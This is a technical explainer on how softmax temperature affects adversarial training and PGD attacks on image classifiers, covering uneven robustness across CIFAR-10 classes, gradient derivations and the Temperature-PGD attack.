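# Softmax temperature in adversarial training and uneven robustness across classes

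## Adversarial training, softmax temperature and uneven robustness

Adversarial training is a method for making image classifiers harder to fool. A classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that assigns an image to one of a fixed set of classes. Changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice can make an ordinary classifier assign the wrong class, often with high confidence, and an attacker who knows the network can compute such changes at will. Adversarial training, which is still the dominant defence, computes these changes throughout training and teaches the network to label the altered images correctly.

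Adversarial training also works much better for some classes than for others. Most of this research uses CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes of equal size. Under attack, a typical adversarially trained network correctly classifies about seven in ten car pictures but only about one in four cat pictures. Researchers have tried many remedies. One of the easiest is to change the softmax temperature, a single number in the formula that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities.

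### Logits, softmax and temperature

For an image x, the network computes one raw score per class, z_1 up to z_C. These scores are the logits, and the prediction is simply the class with the largest one. Training needs something smoother than a bare winner, so a function named softmax converts the logits into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The temperature, T, is 1 by default. Suppose a picture of a cat gets the logits 3 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for truck. At T = 1 the probabilities are 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5%. At T = 0.5 they sharpen to 87.9%, 11.9% and 0.2%, and at T = 5 they soften to 42.2%, 34.6% and 23.2%. The order of the classes stays the same, so changing T in a finished network changes none of its predictions. But it does change the loss, the number that training tries to lower, and its gradients.

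The usual loss is cross-entropy, −Σ_k q_k log p_k, where q is the target distribution. With a "hard" label, q puts all the probability on the true class y, so the loss simplifies to −log p_y. For the cat picture, this loss is 0.13 at T = 0.5, 0.35 at T = 1 and 0.86 at T = 5. A soft label spreads q over several classes, for instance 80% on cat, 15% on dog and the remaining 5% split among the others.

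Temperature became a common tool in deep learning through distillation, the practice of training a small network on the outputs of a large one. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) used a high T to turn the large network's outputs into soft labels, trained the small network at the same T, and set T back to 1 after training. They multiplied the soft-label part of the loss by T² to keep its weight steady, because its gradients shrink as 1/T². Adjusting T in a training loss without such a correction changes the strength of the learning signal as well as its shape.

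### Adversarial training and PGD

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put adversarial training into the form that nearly all later work uses, a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of the average, over images x with labels y, of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, L for the loss and δ for the perturbation, which may change each colour value of each pixel by at most ε. The inner maximisation searches for the perturbation that raises the loss most, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce the resulting loss.

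Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so training approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one update:

x_new = Π( x_old + α · sign(∇L) )

The attack begins at a random point inside the allowed range around the original image. It computes the gradient ∇L of the loss with respect to the image, which gives, for every colour value, the direction of change that raises the loss and how steeply the loss rises. The sign operation keeps only the direction, so every value moves by exactly α, up or down. The projection Π then sets any value more than ε from the original back to the edge of the range. These steps repeat for a fixed number of rounds, and the outer minimisation then updates the weights on the resulting image as if it were ordinary training data. In this basic form the attack is untargeted, meaning that it lowers the network's confidence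 in the true class without aiming for a particular wrong class. A targeted attack pushes towards one chosen wrong class.

Danskin's theorem would justify that weight update if the loss were smooth and the maximisation exact, but neither holds for real networks. The case for PGD is therefore empirical. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points for each of a handful of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, and the final losses for each image clustered tightly, with no outliers. Their CIFAR-10 network, trained against a 7-step attack with step size 2 and ε = 8 (on the 0–255 colour scale), classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly and 45.8% of images under a 20-step attack. The same network scored 56.1% against the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one big step instead of many small ones. Robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies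 correctly under attack, therefore depends on the attack and is hard to interpret unless the attack is reported too.

### TRADES and its weight β

The other standard recipe comes from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split robust error into two parts: images that the network gets wrong anyway, and images that it gets right but that lie so close to a decision boundary that a small push carries them over. Their method, TRADES, has one term for each. In the notation of later papers the loss is

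L(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ of KL( f(x), f(x′) )

where f(x) is the network's vector of probabilities and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another. The first term asks for correct answers on clean images. The second asks for the same answer on the perturbed image x′ as on the clean one, whatever that answer is, so the true label plays no part in the TRADES attack. (The search has to begin with a little random noise, because at x itself the divergence is zero and so is its gradient.)

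The weight β controls the balance between the terms. When Zhang and colleagues raised β from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a fairly small network, robust accuracy rose from 26.5% to 50.6% and clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. With β = 6 and a larger network, they reached 84.9% on clean images and 56.6% under 20-step PGD. Most later work also sets β = 6.

### The usual test

Most CIFAR-10 experiments use a perturbation limit of 8/255, or about 0.031 when colour values run from 0 to 1. They use 10 steps of PGD for training (PGD-10) and 20 for testing (PGD-20).

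PGD-20 alone is not a reliable test because of gradient masking, in which a network's uninformative gradients keep PGD from finding errors that exist. Zhang and colleagues' comparison table lists five earlier CIFAR-10 defences of this kind that looked strong when published, but better attacks cut their robust accuracy to between 0% and 15%. Researchers now usually add AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020). Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically. One uses cross-entropy as its loss, and the other uses a ratio of logit differences that stays the same when all logits grow or shrink together. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses a decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients,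 so gradient masking cannot stop it. An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that published robust models for CIFAR-10 score between 27% and 64% on this test at ε = 8/255, with clean accuracy between 82% and 94%.

### Who gains from adversarial training

All the figures so far are averages over classes. Around 2020 several groups, working independently, looked underneath them. The fullest table comes from Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, who attacked CIFAR-10 networks and counted survivors class by class:

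| Class | Standard adversarial training, FGSM | Standard adversarial training, PGD | TRADES, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 73.7 | 63.8 | 67.8 |
| Car | 81.2 | 71.6 | 80.6 |
| Bird | 51.9 | 39.1 | 37.8 |
| Cat | 41.5 | 25.3 | 29.4 |
| Deer | 54.2 | 36.7 | 40.6 |
| Dog | 49.4 | 38.6 | 43.9 |
| Frog | 73.9 | 57.4 | 59.3 |
| Horse | 72.5 | 59.5 | 66.9 |
| Ship | 78.5 | 63.1 | 71.8 |
| Truck | 78.5 | 66.8 | 65.6 |
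| Average | 65.5 | 52.1 | 56.3 |

Robust accuracy averages 52.1% but ranges from 71.6% on cars to 25.3% on cats. Bird, cat, deer and dog fall below the average, so we call them the hard classes here and the other six easy. Moving from the one-step attack to PGD lowers accuracy by 9.6 points on cars and 16.2 points on cats, so a weak attack understates the gap between them. Across four defences and five attacks, cars always ranked first and cats last.

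*To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) found similar results on another network, with about 67% robust accuracy on cars and 17% on cats. It also measured error on clean images, where the comparison with ordinary training is fairer because an ordinary network has no robustness in any class. Adversarial training raised clean error the most on cats, from 11.3% to 34.8%, even though cats also had the lowest robust accuracy. Clean error rose from 10.0% to 26.9% on dogs and from 1.8% to 6.1% on cars.

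Xu and colleagues use a toy model of two classes to argue that this unevenness is not just a result of lower average accuracy. Each class is a cloud of points with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) spread. The clouds have mirrored centres, and one is K times as wide as the other. The wide class is harder even for ordinary training. For the best linear boundary, guarding against perturbations of size ε is exactly equivalent to moving each centre ε towards the other in every coordinate, which shifts the boundary towards the wide class. Clean error then rises on the hard class and falls on the easy one, so robust training can redistribute errors as well as add them. The model captures a tendency but leaves out a good deal. It has only two classes and a linear boundary, and although its easy class improves, results on real images of cars get somewhat worse.

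It mainly leaves out how much the classes resemble each other. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) registered their experiments in advance, then tested whether the pattern came from the network or from the data. They compared class-by-class accuracy profiles between architectures and between training settings, using cosine similarity, where 1 means an identical profile. On CIFAR-10, every pair of architectures scored above 0.93, and changing the optimiser, learning-rate schedule or weight decay left the similarity above 0.97. Those were ordinary networks, but the similarity between five adversarially trained ImageNet models was also above 0.92. These results suggest that the pattern comes from the data. The paper's confusion table, which counts how often the network mistakes each class for each other class, was close to symmetric. For example, the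 network mistook cats for dogs about as often as the reverse.

Tian and colleagues found this rough symmetry under attack on all six datasets they tried. The classes that models confuse look similar. In SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, models mistake 6 for 8 and 8 for 6. In CIFAR-10 and the similar STL-10, they confuse animals with other animals and vehicles with other vehicles, but almost never mistake a dog for a truck. To test whether the similar class causes the errors, Tian and colleagues removed the dog class from CIFAR-10 and retrained. Of the 200 cat images previously classified as dogs under attack, the retrained model classified 119 correctly under attack and still misclassified the other 81. This suggests that similar classes account for much of the problem, but not all of it.

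The gap varied widely across the six datasets. It reached about 6 points on MNIST (handwritten digits, nearly all easy to classify), 40 to 50 on SVHN, CIFAR-10, STL-10 and CIFAR-100, and up to 80 on a sample of ImageNet classes. Clean accuracy only partly indicates which classes are vulnerable, because classes with equal accuracy can lie at quite different distances from the decision boundary, as *Fairness Through Robustness* (Nanda, Dooley and colleagues, 2020) pointed out.

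### Measuring the imbalance

Four measures recur in this literature. Here a_c is the robust accuracy of class c, C is the number of classes and ā is the average of a_c over all classes. The last two columns show the value of each measure for the PGD results above.

| Measure | Formula | Standard | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class robust accuracy | min over c of a_c | 25.3 | 29.4 |
| Class-wise variance (CV) | (1/C) Σ_c (a_c − ā)² | 224.3 | 263.6 |
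| Maximum class-wise discrepancy (MCD) | max a_c − min a_c | 46.3 | 51.1 |
| Normalised standard deviation (NSD) | √CV / ā | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Which network counts as fairer depends on the measure. TRADES is less balanced than standard adversarial training by variance and by discrepancy, but better by worst-class accuracy, because its accuracy on cats is four points higher. The two are about equal by normalised standard deviation, because the TRADES accuracies are more spread out but in proportion to a higher average. A method can also lower the variance just by reducing accuracy on the easy classes. Benz and colleagues came close to this when they gave hard classes more weight in the loss. Robust accuracy on cats rose by about 7 points, while the average over all classes fell from 48.8% to 40.2%. It is probably most honest to report worst-class accuracy alongside the average, and claims of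 better balance that rest on variance alone deserve suspicion.

Worst-class accuracy is noisy because it is computed on only a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test set and a hundredth of the CIFAR-100 test set. On CIFAR-100 it is often 0%. Ahn's *Class-wise Training Dynamics and Fairness in Adversarially Robust Models* reports an average accuracy of 22.3% for standard adversarial training, with 65% for the best class and 0% for the worst. Almost every other method in that comparison also had a worst class at 0%, so worst-class accuracy could not be used to distinguish between them.

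The most quoted figure in this area comes from Tian and colleagues, who reported that class-wise variance on CIFAR-10 was 28 times as high under adversarial training as under ordinary training. Their table gives 284.43 and 10.75, a ratio closer to 26. More importantly, the comparison uses robust accuracy for adversarial training but clean accuracy for ordinary training. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network classifies nearly all clean images correctly, so its accuracy can differ little between classes. Where ordinary training is already uneven, the ratio is much smaller, at about 1.8 on CIFAR-100 and 1.3 on ImageNet, where the variance rises from 501.70 to 637.21. The imbalance grows on every dataset they tried, but the factor of 28 mostly reflects how easy CIFAR-10 is without an attacker.

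### The gap in 2025 and 2026

The gap persists in newer measurements with stronger attacks. In *TRIX*, Medi, Jung and Keuper (2025) trained ResNet-18 with TRADES and tested it at 8/255 with an adaptive version of AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, average robust accuracy was 49.74%, but the worst class had only 23.11%. The corresponding figures were 29.93% and 7.61% on STL-10, and 25.63% and 1.49% on CIFAR-100. Each figure is an average over 25 snapshots from five training runs, because accuracy on single classes varies so much. On CIFAR-10, the spread of the worst-class figure was four times that of the average.

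An audit of published models, *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026), points broadly the same way. It scored 17 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust networks. Cat was the weakest class in 13 of them and dog in the other 4. The paper also concludes that more robust models have larger gaps between classes. Its score is a guaranteed safety margin computed from the network's confidence, not accuracy under attack, and it covers perturbations limited in total size (the ℓ2 norm) rather than per pixel. The conclusion about gaps uses the plain difference between the best and worst class. By the Gini coefficient in the same table, however, which divides by the average, the models with the highest scores are among the most even. CV and NSD disagree in the same way. The evidence that the weak classes stay weak is solid, but whether progress in robustness makes models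 less fair depends on the measure.

Some papers now routinely check for this. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) splits CIFAR-10 into five easy and five hard classes to make sure that the average gain does not come only from the easy ones, and finds improvement in both groups.

All of this happens with equal numbers of training images per class. An older, separate problem arises in "long-tailed" data, where some classes have few images, as in most real collections. The network does badly on these rare classes because it has seen too few examples of them. *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (2026), for example, uses a version of CIFAR-100 whose largest class has 100 times as many images as its smallest, and reports robustness on the rare classes separately. Both problems leave some classes less robust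 than others, and Benz and colleagues borrowed their reweighting idea from long-tailed learning. But class size can't explain the uneven robustness in CIFAR-10, where cats have exactly as many training images as cars.

### Where a temperature can go

A temperature can enter adversarial training in the attack, in the training loss or in the soft labels.

The PGD attack follows the gradient of a loss computed from z / T, while the weight update keeps T = 1, so the temperature affects training only through the perturbed images. The same change can also be used in an attack meant only for testing. Tian and colleagues built one, Temperature-PGD, that finds more errors in hard classes.

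The outer minimisation divides the logits by T before computing the cross-entropy loss. This does not change which logit is largest, so T can be dropped at test time and affects predictions only through the learned weights. The network may cancel part of the scaling by learning larger or smaller logits.

When T is applied to the soft labels, it changes the training target but not the network's own output. It sets how much probability a cat picture's label gives to "dog", and T can be different for each class. *FERD* (2025) describes an earlier method, ABSLD, roughly as adjusting the smoothness of the labels class by class to narrow the gaps in error between classes.

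Standard adversarial training uses the same cross-entropy for the attack and the training loss, so the two are easy to confuse. If the code calls one function for both, changing the softmax temperature in that function changes both the perturbed images and the weight update, and any gain could come from either.

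## How temperature changes the direction of an untargeted attack

The softmax temperature used in an attack sets how much each wrong class contributes to the direction of a PGD step, and so changes the perturbed images.

### The gradient at temperature T

For an image x with true class y, the cross-entropy loss at temperature T is

L = −z_y / T + log Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Its gradient with respect to the image is

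∇L = (1/T) · ( Σ_j p_j(T) ∇z_j − ∇z_y )

where p_j(T) is the probability of class j at temperature T. The probabilities add up to 1, so ∇z_y can go inside the sum, where the term for the true class cancels:

∇L = (1/T) · Σ_{j≠y} p_j(T) ∇(z_j − z_y)

*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives the same expression with a multiplier c in place of 1/T. Each wrong class pushes the image in the direction that closes the gap between its logit and the true class's logit, and the push is weighted by the wrong class's probability.

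It helps to separate the size of the gradient from its direction. The probabilities of the wrong classes add up to 1 − p_y, so

∇L = ((1 − p_y) / T) · Σ_{j≠y} w_j ∇(z_j − z_y), with w_j = exp(z_j / T) / Σ_{k≠y} exp(z_k / T)

The weights w_j add up to 1, and the ratio of w_j to w_k for two wrong classes j and k is exp((z_j − z_k) / T). If class j's logit is 2 higher than class k's, it gets 55 times the weight at T = 0.5, 7.4 times at T = 1 and only 1.2 times at T = 10. A low temperature therefore directs the attack toward the nearest wrong class, meaning the one with the highest logit, while a high temperature spreads the attack almost evenly across the wrong classes. The weights do not depend on the true class's logit.

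The factor in front, (1 − p_y) / T, is positive and the same for every pixel. PGD keeps only the sign of each component, so this factor drops out and T matters only through the weights w_j. With two classes, as in the toy model of Xu and colleagues, the only wrong class always has weight 1, so T has no effect on the direction. The weights depend only on the ratio z / T, so a network with logits twice as large needs twice the temperature to get the same weights, and a value of T that works on one network may not work on another.

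The analysis above applies to attacks on cross-entropy. The TRADES attack instead maximizes a KL divergence, whose gradient is (1/T) Σ_k (p_k(x′) − p_k(x)) ∇z_k if both sets of probabilities use the same T. This attack raises the logits of classes that have gained probability relative to the clean image and lowers the logits of classes that have lost it.

### A worked example

Suppose a two-pixel picture of a cat gets logits of 2.0 for cat, 1.5 for dog and −1.0 for truck. The gradient of the dog logit minus the cat logit is (1, −0.5), so brightening the first pixel raises the dog logit relative to the cat logit, and brightening the second lowers it. The gradient of the truck logit minus the cat logit is (−0.2, 1). The dog logit is 2.5 above the truck logit, so dog's share of the weight is 1 / (1 + exp(−2.5 / T)). The table shows one PGD step of size 0.1 at three temperatures.

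| T | Dog's share | Weighted gradient | Signs | Cat's lead over dog | Cat's lead over truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | about 100% | (1.00, −0.50) | (+, −) | 0.50 → 0.35 | 3.00 → 3.12 |
| 1 | 92% | (0.91, −0.39) | (+, −) | 0.50 → 0.35 | 3.00 → 3.12 |
| 10 | 56% | (0.47, 0.16) | (+, +) | 0.50 → 0.45 | 3.00 → 2.92 |

The steps at T = 0.2 and T = 1 are identical because the signs agree, even though the weights differ. The second pixel flips at about T = 3.6, where truck's share reaches one third. Above that temperature, each step cuts cat's lead over dog by only a third as much, but it also cuts cat's lead over truck, which the other attacks increase. A real CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and these flip at different temperatures or not at all, so the overall change is more gradual.

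If these rates stay constant and each pixel may change by 0.5 in total, the attack at T = 1 ends with dog ahead of cat by 0.25. The attack at T = 10 ends with cat still ahead by 0.25, so it fails to find an adversarial example even though one exists. In training, the network would be trained on a cat picture pushed firmly towards dog at T = 1, but only slightly towards both wrong classes at T = 10.

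The direction also shifts during an attack because every step changes the logits. The first step at T = 1 increases dog's lead over truck from 2.5 to 2.77 and its share from 92% to 94%. At low temperatures, the attack tends to keep moving toward whichever class it favoured at the start.

### Very low temperatures

As T approaches zero, all the weight goes to the wrong class with the highest logit, the runner-up when the network is still right. The attack becomes a margin attack, which simply maximises that class's logit minus the true one. The loss itself can be rewritten to show this:

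L = log(1 + exp(S / T)), with S = T · log Σ_{j≠y} exp((z_j − z_y) / T)

L increases with S, so maximising one maximises the other. S is a smoothed version of the largest gap z_j − z_y. It is never below that gap and exceeds it by at most T · log(C − 1), which is 2.2T for ten classes. At a low temperature, S is positive almost exactly when the network is wrong. At a high temperature, S can be large even when every gap is negative and the network is still right.

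In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) make this mismatch their main objection to standard attacks. An image can have a high cross-entropy loss and still be classified correctly. Suppose one perturbation leaves the true class at 11%, a second class at 9% and eight others at 10% each, and another leaves the true class at 49% and one wrong class at 51%. Only the second perturbation fools the network. At T = 1, the losses are 2.21 and 0.71, so an attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks the first. At T = 0.05, the losses are 0.79 and 1.17, so the attacker picks the second. Robey and colleagues use the same smoothing, with 1/T written as μ, but they call it a lower bound on the largest gap when it is an upper bound.

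They also construct a case where the attack fails. A linear classifier with two inputs has the logits (−x₂, −x₁, x₁). The image is (0, −1), so the logits are (1, 0, 0) and the first class is correct. The perturbation may have a Euclidean length of up to 0.8. Maximising cross-entropy at T = 1 gives the perturbation (0, 0.8), which lowers the first logit without changing the other two. The logits become (0.2, 0, 0), so the classification is still correct. A margin attack targeting the third class moves the image diagonally, by (0.57, 0.57). The logits become (0.43, −0.57, 0.57), so the classifier wrongly picks the third class.

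Robey and colleagues replace the loss, but here a lower temperature is enough to make the attack succeed. At T = 0.5, maximising cross-entropy gives a perturbation of roughly (0.48, 0.64) and logits of (0.36, −0.48, 0.48). The attack fails at T = 1 partly because the Euclidean limit forces a trade-off between the two inputs. If each input could change by 0.8 independently, as in the per-pixel attacks used on CIFAR-10, the attack would succeed at T = 1 too.

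A margin attack targets the wrong class with the highest logit, but a smaller perturbation can sometimes reach another wrong class, because the gap to that class's logit closes faster. Robey and colleagues deal with this by running a separate attack towards every wrong class and keeping the best result, which takes more computation.

Some measurements suggest that the runner-up alone is not the best target either. Yu and colleagues ran 100-step attacks on 15 published CIFAR-10 models with three losses: cross-entropy at T = 1, a margin loss, and cross-entropy rescaled at every step by a temperature proportional to the gap between the two highest logits. On a TRADES model, robust accuracy was 55.2% under plain cross-entropy, 53.9% under the margin loss and 53.3% under the rescaled loss. The margin loss was stronger than plain cross-entropy on 12 of the 15 models. The rescaled loss was stronger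 than plain cross-entropy on all 15 and the margin loss on 14.

Yu and colleagues credit the rescaling with reducing rounding errors. But it also changes the weights w_j, and the margin loss still did worse even though it has no exponentials that could round to zero. Keeping some weight on the other wrong classes probably helps. These figures are averages over classes, so they measure the attack's strength but not its balance across classes.

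### Very high temperatures

As T grows, every weight approaches 1 / (C − 1), and the attack lowers the true class's logit relative to the average of all the logits. Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Logit Margin Matters*, take this one step further. They study targeted attacks, which lower the loss for a chosen class t, so the same formula applies with t in place of y and the step reversed. The last layer of a network computes each logit as z_j = W_j · h, plus a constant, where h is the network's internal description of the image and W_j is a vector of weights for class j. At large T every probability is about 1/N for N classes, and the gradient of the loss with respect to h is approximately

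−W_t / T + (1 / (N·T)) Σ_j W_j ≈ −W_t / T

The second term disappears if the class vectors sum to roughly zero. Weng and colleagues assume that they do. This is reasonable because the cross-entropy gradients for the class vectors always sum to zero, so training leaves the sum of the vectors close to its small random starting value.

The remaining gradient is that of a simpler "logit loss", −z_t, divided by T, and the sign step removes the division. At very high temperature, a targeted attack therefore only raises the target's logit, and an untargeted attack only lowers the true class's logit, without favoring any particular wrong class.

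Experiments by Weng and colleagues agree with the approximation. They made adversarial images on ResNet-50, an ImageNet network, and counted how often another network, DenseNet-121, assigned them to the target class. After 300 steps the success rate was 42.7% at T = 1, 77.8% at T = 5 and 72.3% at T = 100, against 71.8% for the logit loss. They explain the poor result at T = 1 by gradients that shrink once the target class is well ahead. This explanation is incomplete, since the sign step discards the overall size of the gradient. Size can still matter through rounding or the momentum term, which averages gradients over several steps, but the change in direction is another plausible cause.

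### Rounding at low temperature

In exact arithmetic, T could be arbitrarily close to zero, but 32-bit numbers limit how small it can be in practice. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) shows that standard code fails in two stages as the true class's lead grows. The code computes the true class's part of the gradient as p_y − 1, which becomes zero once the true logit leads by about 16.6, because p_y then rounds to exactly 1. The wrong classes' parts stay nonzero until the lead reaches about 88, because 32-bit numbers can represent much smaller values near zero than differences from 1.

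At temperature T, the relevant lead is the difference in logits divided by T. If the cat logit leads the dog logit by only 0.5, it reaches the first limit at about T = 0.03 and the second at about T = 0.006. Between the two, the attack still pushes the dog logit up but no longer pushes the cat logit down. Beyond the second limit, the whole gradient is zero, so its sign is zero and the attack leaves the image unchanged. A margin loss avoids both problems, so it is a safer way to get the limit as T approaches 0. The same rounding occurs at T = 1 in networks with very large logits, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) found when testing a defence based on distillation.

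### Are untargeted attacks really targeted?

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting*, Hou, Han and Li (2023) argue that untargeted attacks are in effect targeted at similar classes. They attacked an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network with PGD-20 and found that it classified over 40% of dogs as cats and a similar share of cats as dogs. They reasoned that if an untargeted attack could go in any direction, its errors should be hard to predict. Based on this claim, their training method, SPAT, gives similar classes more weight.

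The mathematical support is their Lemma 1. It says that for an "oracle" model, one that labels clean data perfectly, the gradient of the loss at T = 1 is

∇L = [ Σ_{j≠y} p_j W_j ] ∇h

The attack then moves the image towards a mixture of the wrong classes' vectors, weighted by their probabilities. But the proof has a gap. Its second-to-last line is correct and contains another term, (p_y − 1) W_y ∇h, which pushes the image away from its true class. Hou and colleagues drop this term by setting p_y to 1, but then every other probability is 0 and the entire gradient vanishes. Perfect labelling also doesn't require p_y = 1, since a network can label every image correctly while giving the true class a probability of only 60%.

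The missing term also does not become negligible as p_y approaches 1, because its coefficient has size 1 − p_y, equal to the sum of the wrong classes' coefficients. Adding the same function of the image to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so it should leave the gradient unchanged too. This holds for the exact formula but not for the one in Lemma 1. Standard code does compute Lemma 1's formula when only the true class's part has rounded to zero, but that is a numerical fault, not a property of accurate models.

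The conclusion holds without the lemma. In the exact formula, the weights of wrong classes j and k are still in the ratio p_j / p_k, so the attack favours the wrong class with the highest logit. To link high logits to similar classes, Hou and colleagues note that each logit depends on the length of W_j and on its angle to h, which is their measure of similarity. In a ResNet-18, the lengths for the ten classes lie between 1.08 and 1.13, so the classes differ mainly in angle. Similarity therefore explains most of the attack's direction, but length also has an effect. A 5% difference in length adds 0.5 to a logit of 10, which at T = 1 multiplies the class's weight by about 1.6.

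How strongly an attack is "targeted" depends on T and on the gaps between the wrong logits. In the cat picture, the attack at T = 1 pushes the image almost entirely towards dog, while at T = 10 it barely favours any wrong class. Hou and colleagues consider only T = 1, where the claim is fair for any image with one clearly closest wrong class.

Confusion tables are weaker evidence for the claim than they look, because they record only the class an image ends up in, not the direction of the attack. An attack that favored no particular wrong class would still turn many cats into dogs, because dog is the closest wrong class at the start. In the worked example, the attack at T = 10 would also reach dog long before truck if it had a large enough perturbation budget.

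A larger study has a related problem, because each of its attacks aimed at a chosen class. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) examined 289,244 adversarial images that fooled a network other than the one used to make them. About 71% were classified as one of the top five classes predicted for the original image. Of those made from pictures of dogs and their relatives, 84.6% were classified as another class in the same group, although that group covers 130 of the 1,000 classes. For birds, with 59 classes, the figure was 71.4%. These results support the idea that similar classes attract errors, even when the attack aims elsewhere. They don't support the claim about the direction of untargeted attacks, which rests on the gradient.

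### The same gradient in the weight update

In the outer minimisation, the gradient has the same form but is taken with respect to the network's weights θ:

∇_θ L = ((1 − p_y) / T) · Σ_{j≠y} w_j ∇_θ (z_j − z_y)

The attack treats each image separately and keeps only the signs of the gradient, so the factor in front doesn't affect it. The weight update sums the gradients of many images, so there the factor determines how much each image counts. The table gives the factor for three invented images in a three-class problem: a cat that the network misclassifies as a dog, the cat from the worked example, and a car that is easy to classify.

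| Picture | Logits (true class first) | T = 0.2 | T = 1 | T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, misclassified | 1, 2, −1 | 4.97 | 0.74 | 0.066 |
| Cat, narrowly correct | 2, 1.5, −1 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.063 |
| Car, clearly correct | 5, 2, 0 | 0.0000015 | 0.054 | 0.057 |

At T = 1, the narrowly correct cat image counts about seven times as much as the car image. At T = 0.2, it counts about 250,000 times as much, and at T = 10 all three images count almost equally. The temperature in the training loss therefore changes how much each image counts, as well as how much each wrong class counts within an image. Since hard classes contain more images that are misclassified or only just correct, a low temperature shifts training towards those classes even without explicit class weights.

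Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*, reach the same conclusion from the gradients of the last layer. They say that low temperatures concentrate learning on misclassified images and error-prone classes, while high temperatures spread it more evenly. One sentence in their paper says low temperatures make learning more even, but their equations show the opposite. They also note that 1/T acts like a learning rate, so with plain gradient descent a fair comparison between temperatures may need a different learning rate for each. Optimisers such as Adam, which divide each gradient by a running average of its size, remove most of this common factor but not the differences between images.

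The loss used in contrastive learning, which trains a network to place two versions of one image close together and different images far apart, has the same structure. *Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2022) splits the gradient of this loss into the same two parts, an overall factor for each image and relative weights for the other images. Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, tried both temperature extremes as training objectives. The network learned nothing useful in the limit of zero temperature, where only the nearest other image counts, and in the limit of infinite temperature its features performed clearly worse than those from the ordinary loss.

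A very low temperature can therefore be a reasonable choice for an attack even if it would ruin training when used in the loss. Robey and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from theory. They argue that the attacker should maximise the margin, because a positive margin means the model has made an error, while the defender can safely minimise cross-entropy, because it is an upper bound on the error rate (up to a constant factor).

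## Temperature-PGD: an attack that finds more errors in hard classes

Temperature-PGD is PGD with a softmax temperature below 1. Tian and colleagues introduced it in 2021 to test trained networks, so it doesn't change the networks themselves. On CIFAR-10, it found more errors than PGD in all four defences they tried. Hard classes make up 40% of the test images but accounted for 58% to 87% of the net increase in errors, depending on the defence.

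### Why flat confidences weaken PGD

Tian and colleagues argue that PGD cannot find an effective direction for images close to a decision boundary, because the network's probabilities for such images are smooth. Their example is a cat from the CIFAR-10 test set, classified by a network trained with MART, a defence that gives extra weight to images the network gets wrong. Cat still has the highest probability after 1, 10 and 20 steps of PGD. They show their attack working on the same image at T = 0.2.

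The attack divides the logits by T before computing the cross-entropy loss and otherwise follows the PGD update. Tian and colleagues ran 20 steps of size 0.003 from a random start, with a perturbation limit of 0.031. They describe the effect as "virtual power" in the adversarial direction. This effect is the larger share of the weights w_j that a low T gives the leading wrong class.

PGD struggles when many wrong classes share the probability not given to the correct class, because it follows an average of directions that partly cancel. An image can be close to a boundary without having this problem. If a cat image gets 50% for cat, 49% for dog and almost nothing for the other eight classes, dog has nearly all the weight in that average at any temperature up to 1, and PGD heads straight for the boundary.

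To measure flatness, Tian and colleagues define the class-wise variance of confidence (CVC). For class k, with N test images and C possible labels, it is

CVC_k = (1 / (N·C)) · Σ_i Σ_c (p_c^i − p̄^i)²

where p_c^i is the probability of label c for image i, and p̄^i is the average of that image's probabilities. The probabilities add up to 1, so with ten classes this average is always 0.1. CVC is zero for perfectly flat probabilities and 0.09 when one label has everything. In all four defences it was lower for animals than for vehicles. Deer had the lowest value and cat the second lowest.

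CVC is only a rough guide to where a lower temperature will help, because it includes the true class. A cat image with 50% on cat and 50% on dog has a CVC of 0.04, and so does one with 70% on cat and 3.3% on each of the other nine classes. Dog is the obvious target for PGD in the first image, while the wrong classes are almost equally good targets in the second.

### Results on four defences

Tian and colleagues tried values of 2, 5, 10 and 50 for 1/T, or T = 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.02, and reported the result of the strongest attack on each defence. Choosing the strongest attack afterwards is fair because any perturbation within the limit that fools the network reveals a real error. A stricter count would treat an image as robust only if it survived the attack at every temperature, including T = 1, and would find at least as many errors. The search covered only sharpened attacks (T below 1),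 so it doesn't show what T above 1 would do.
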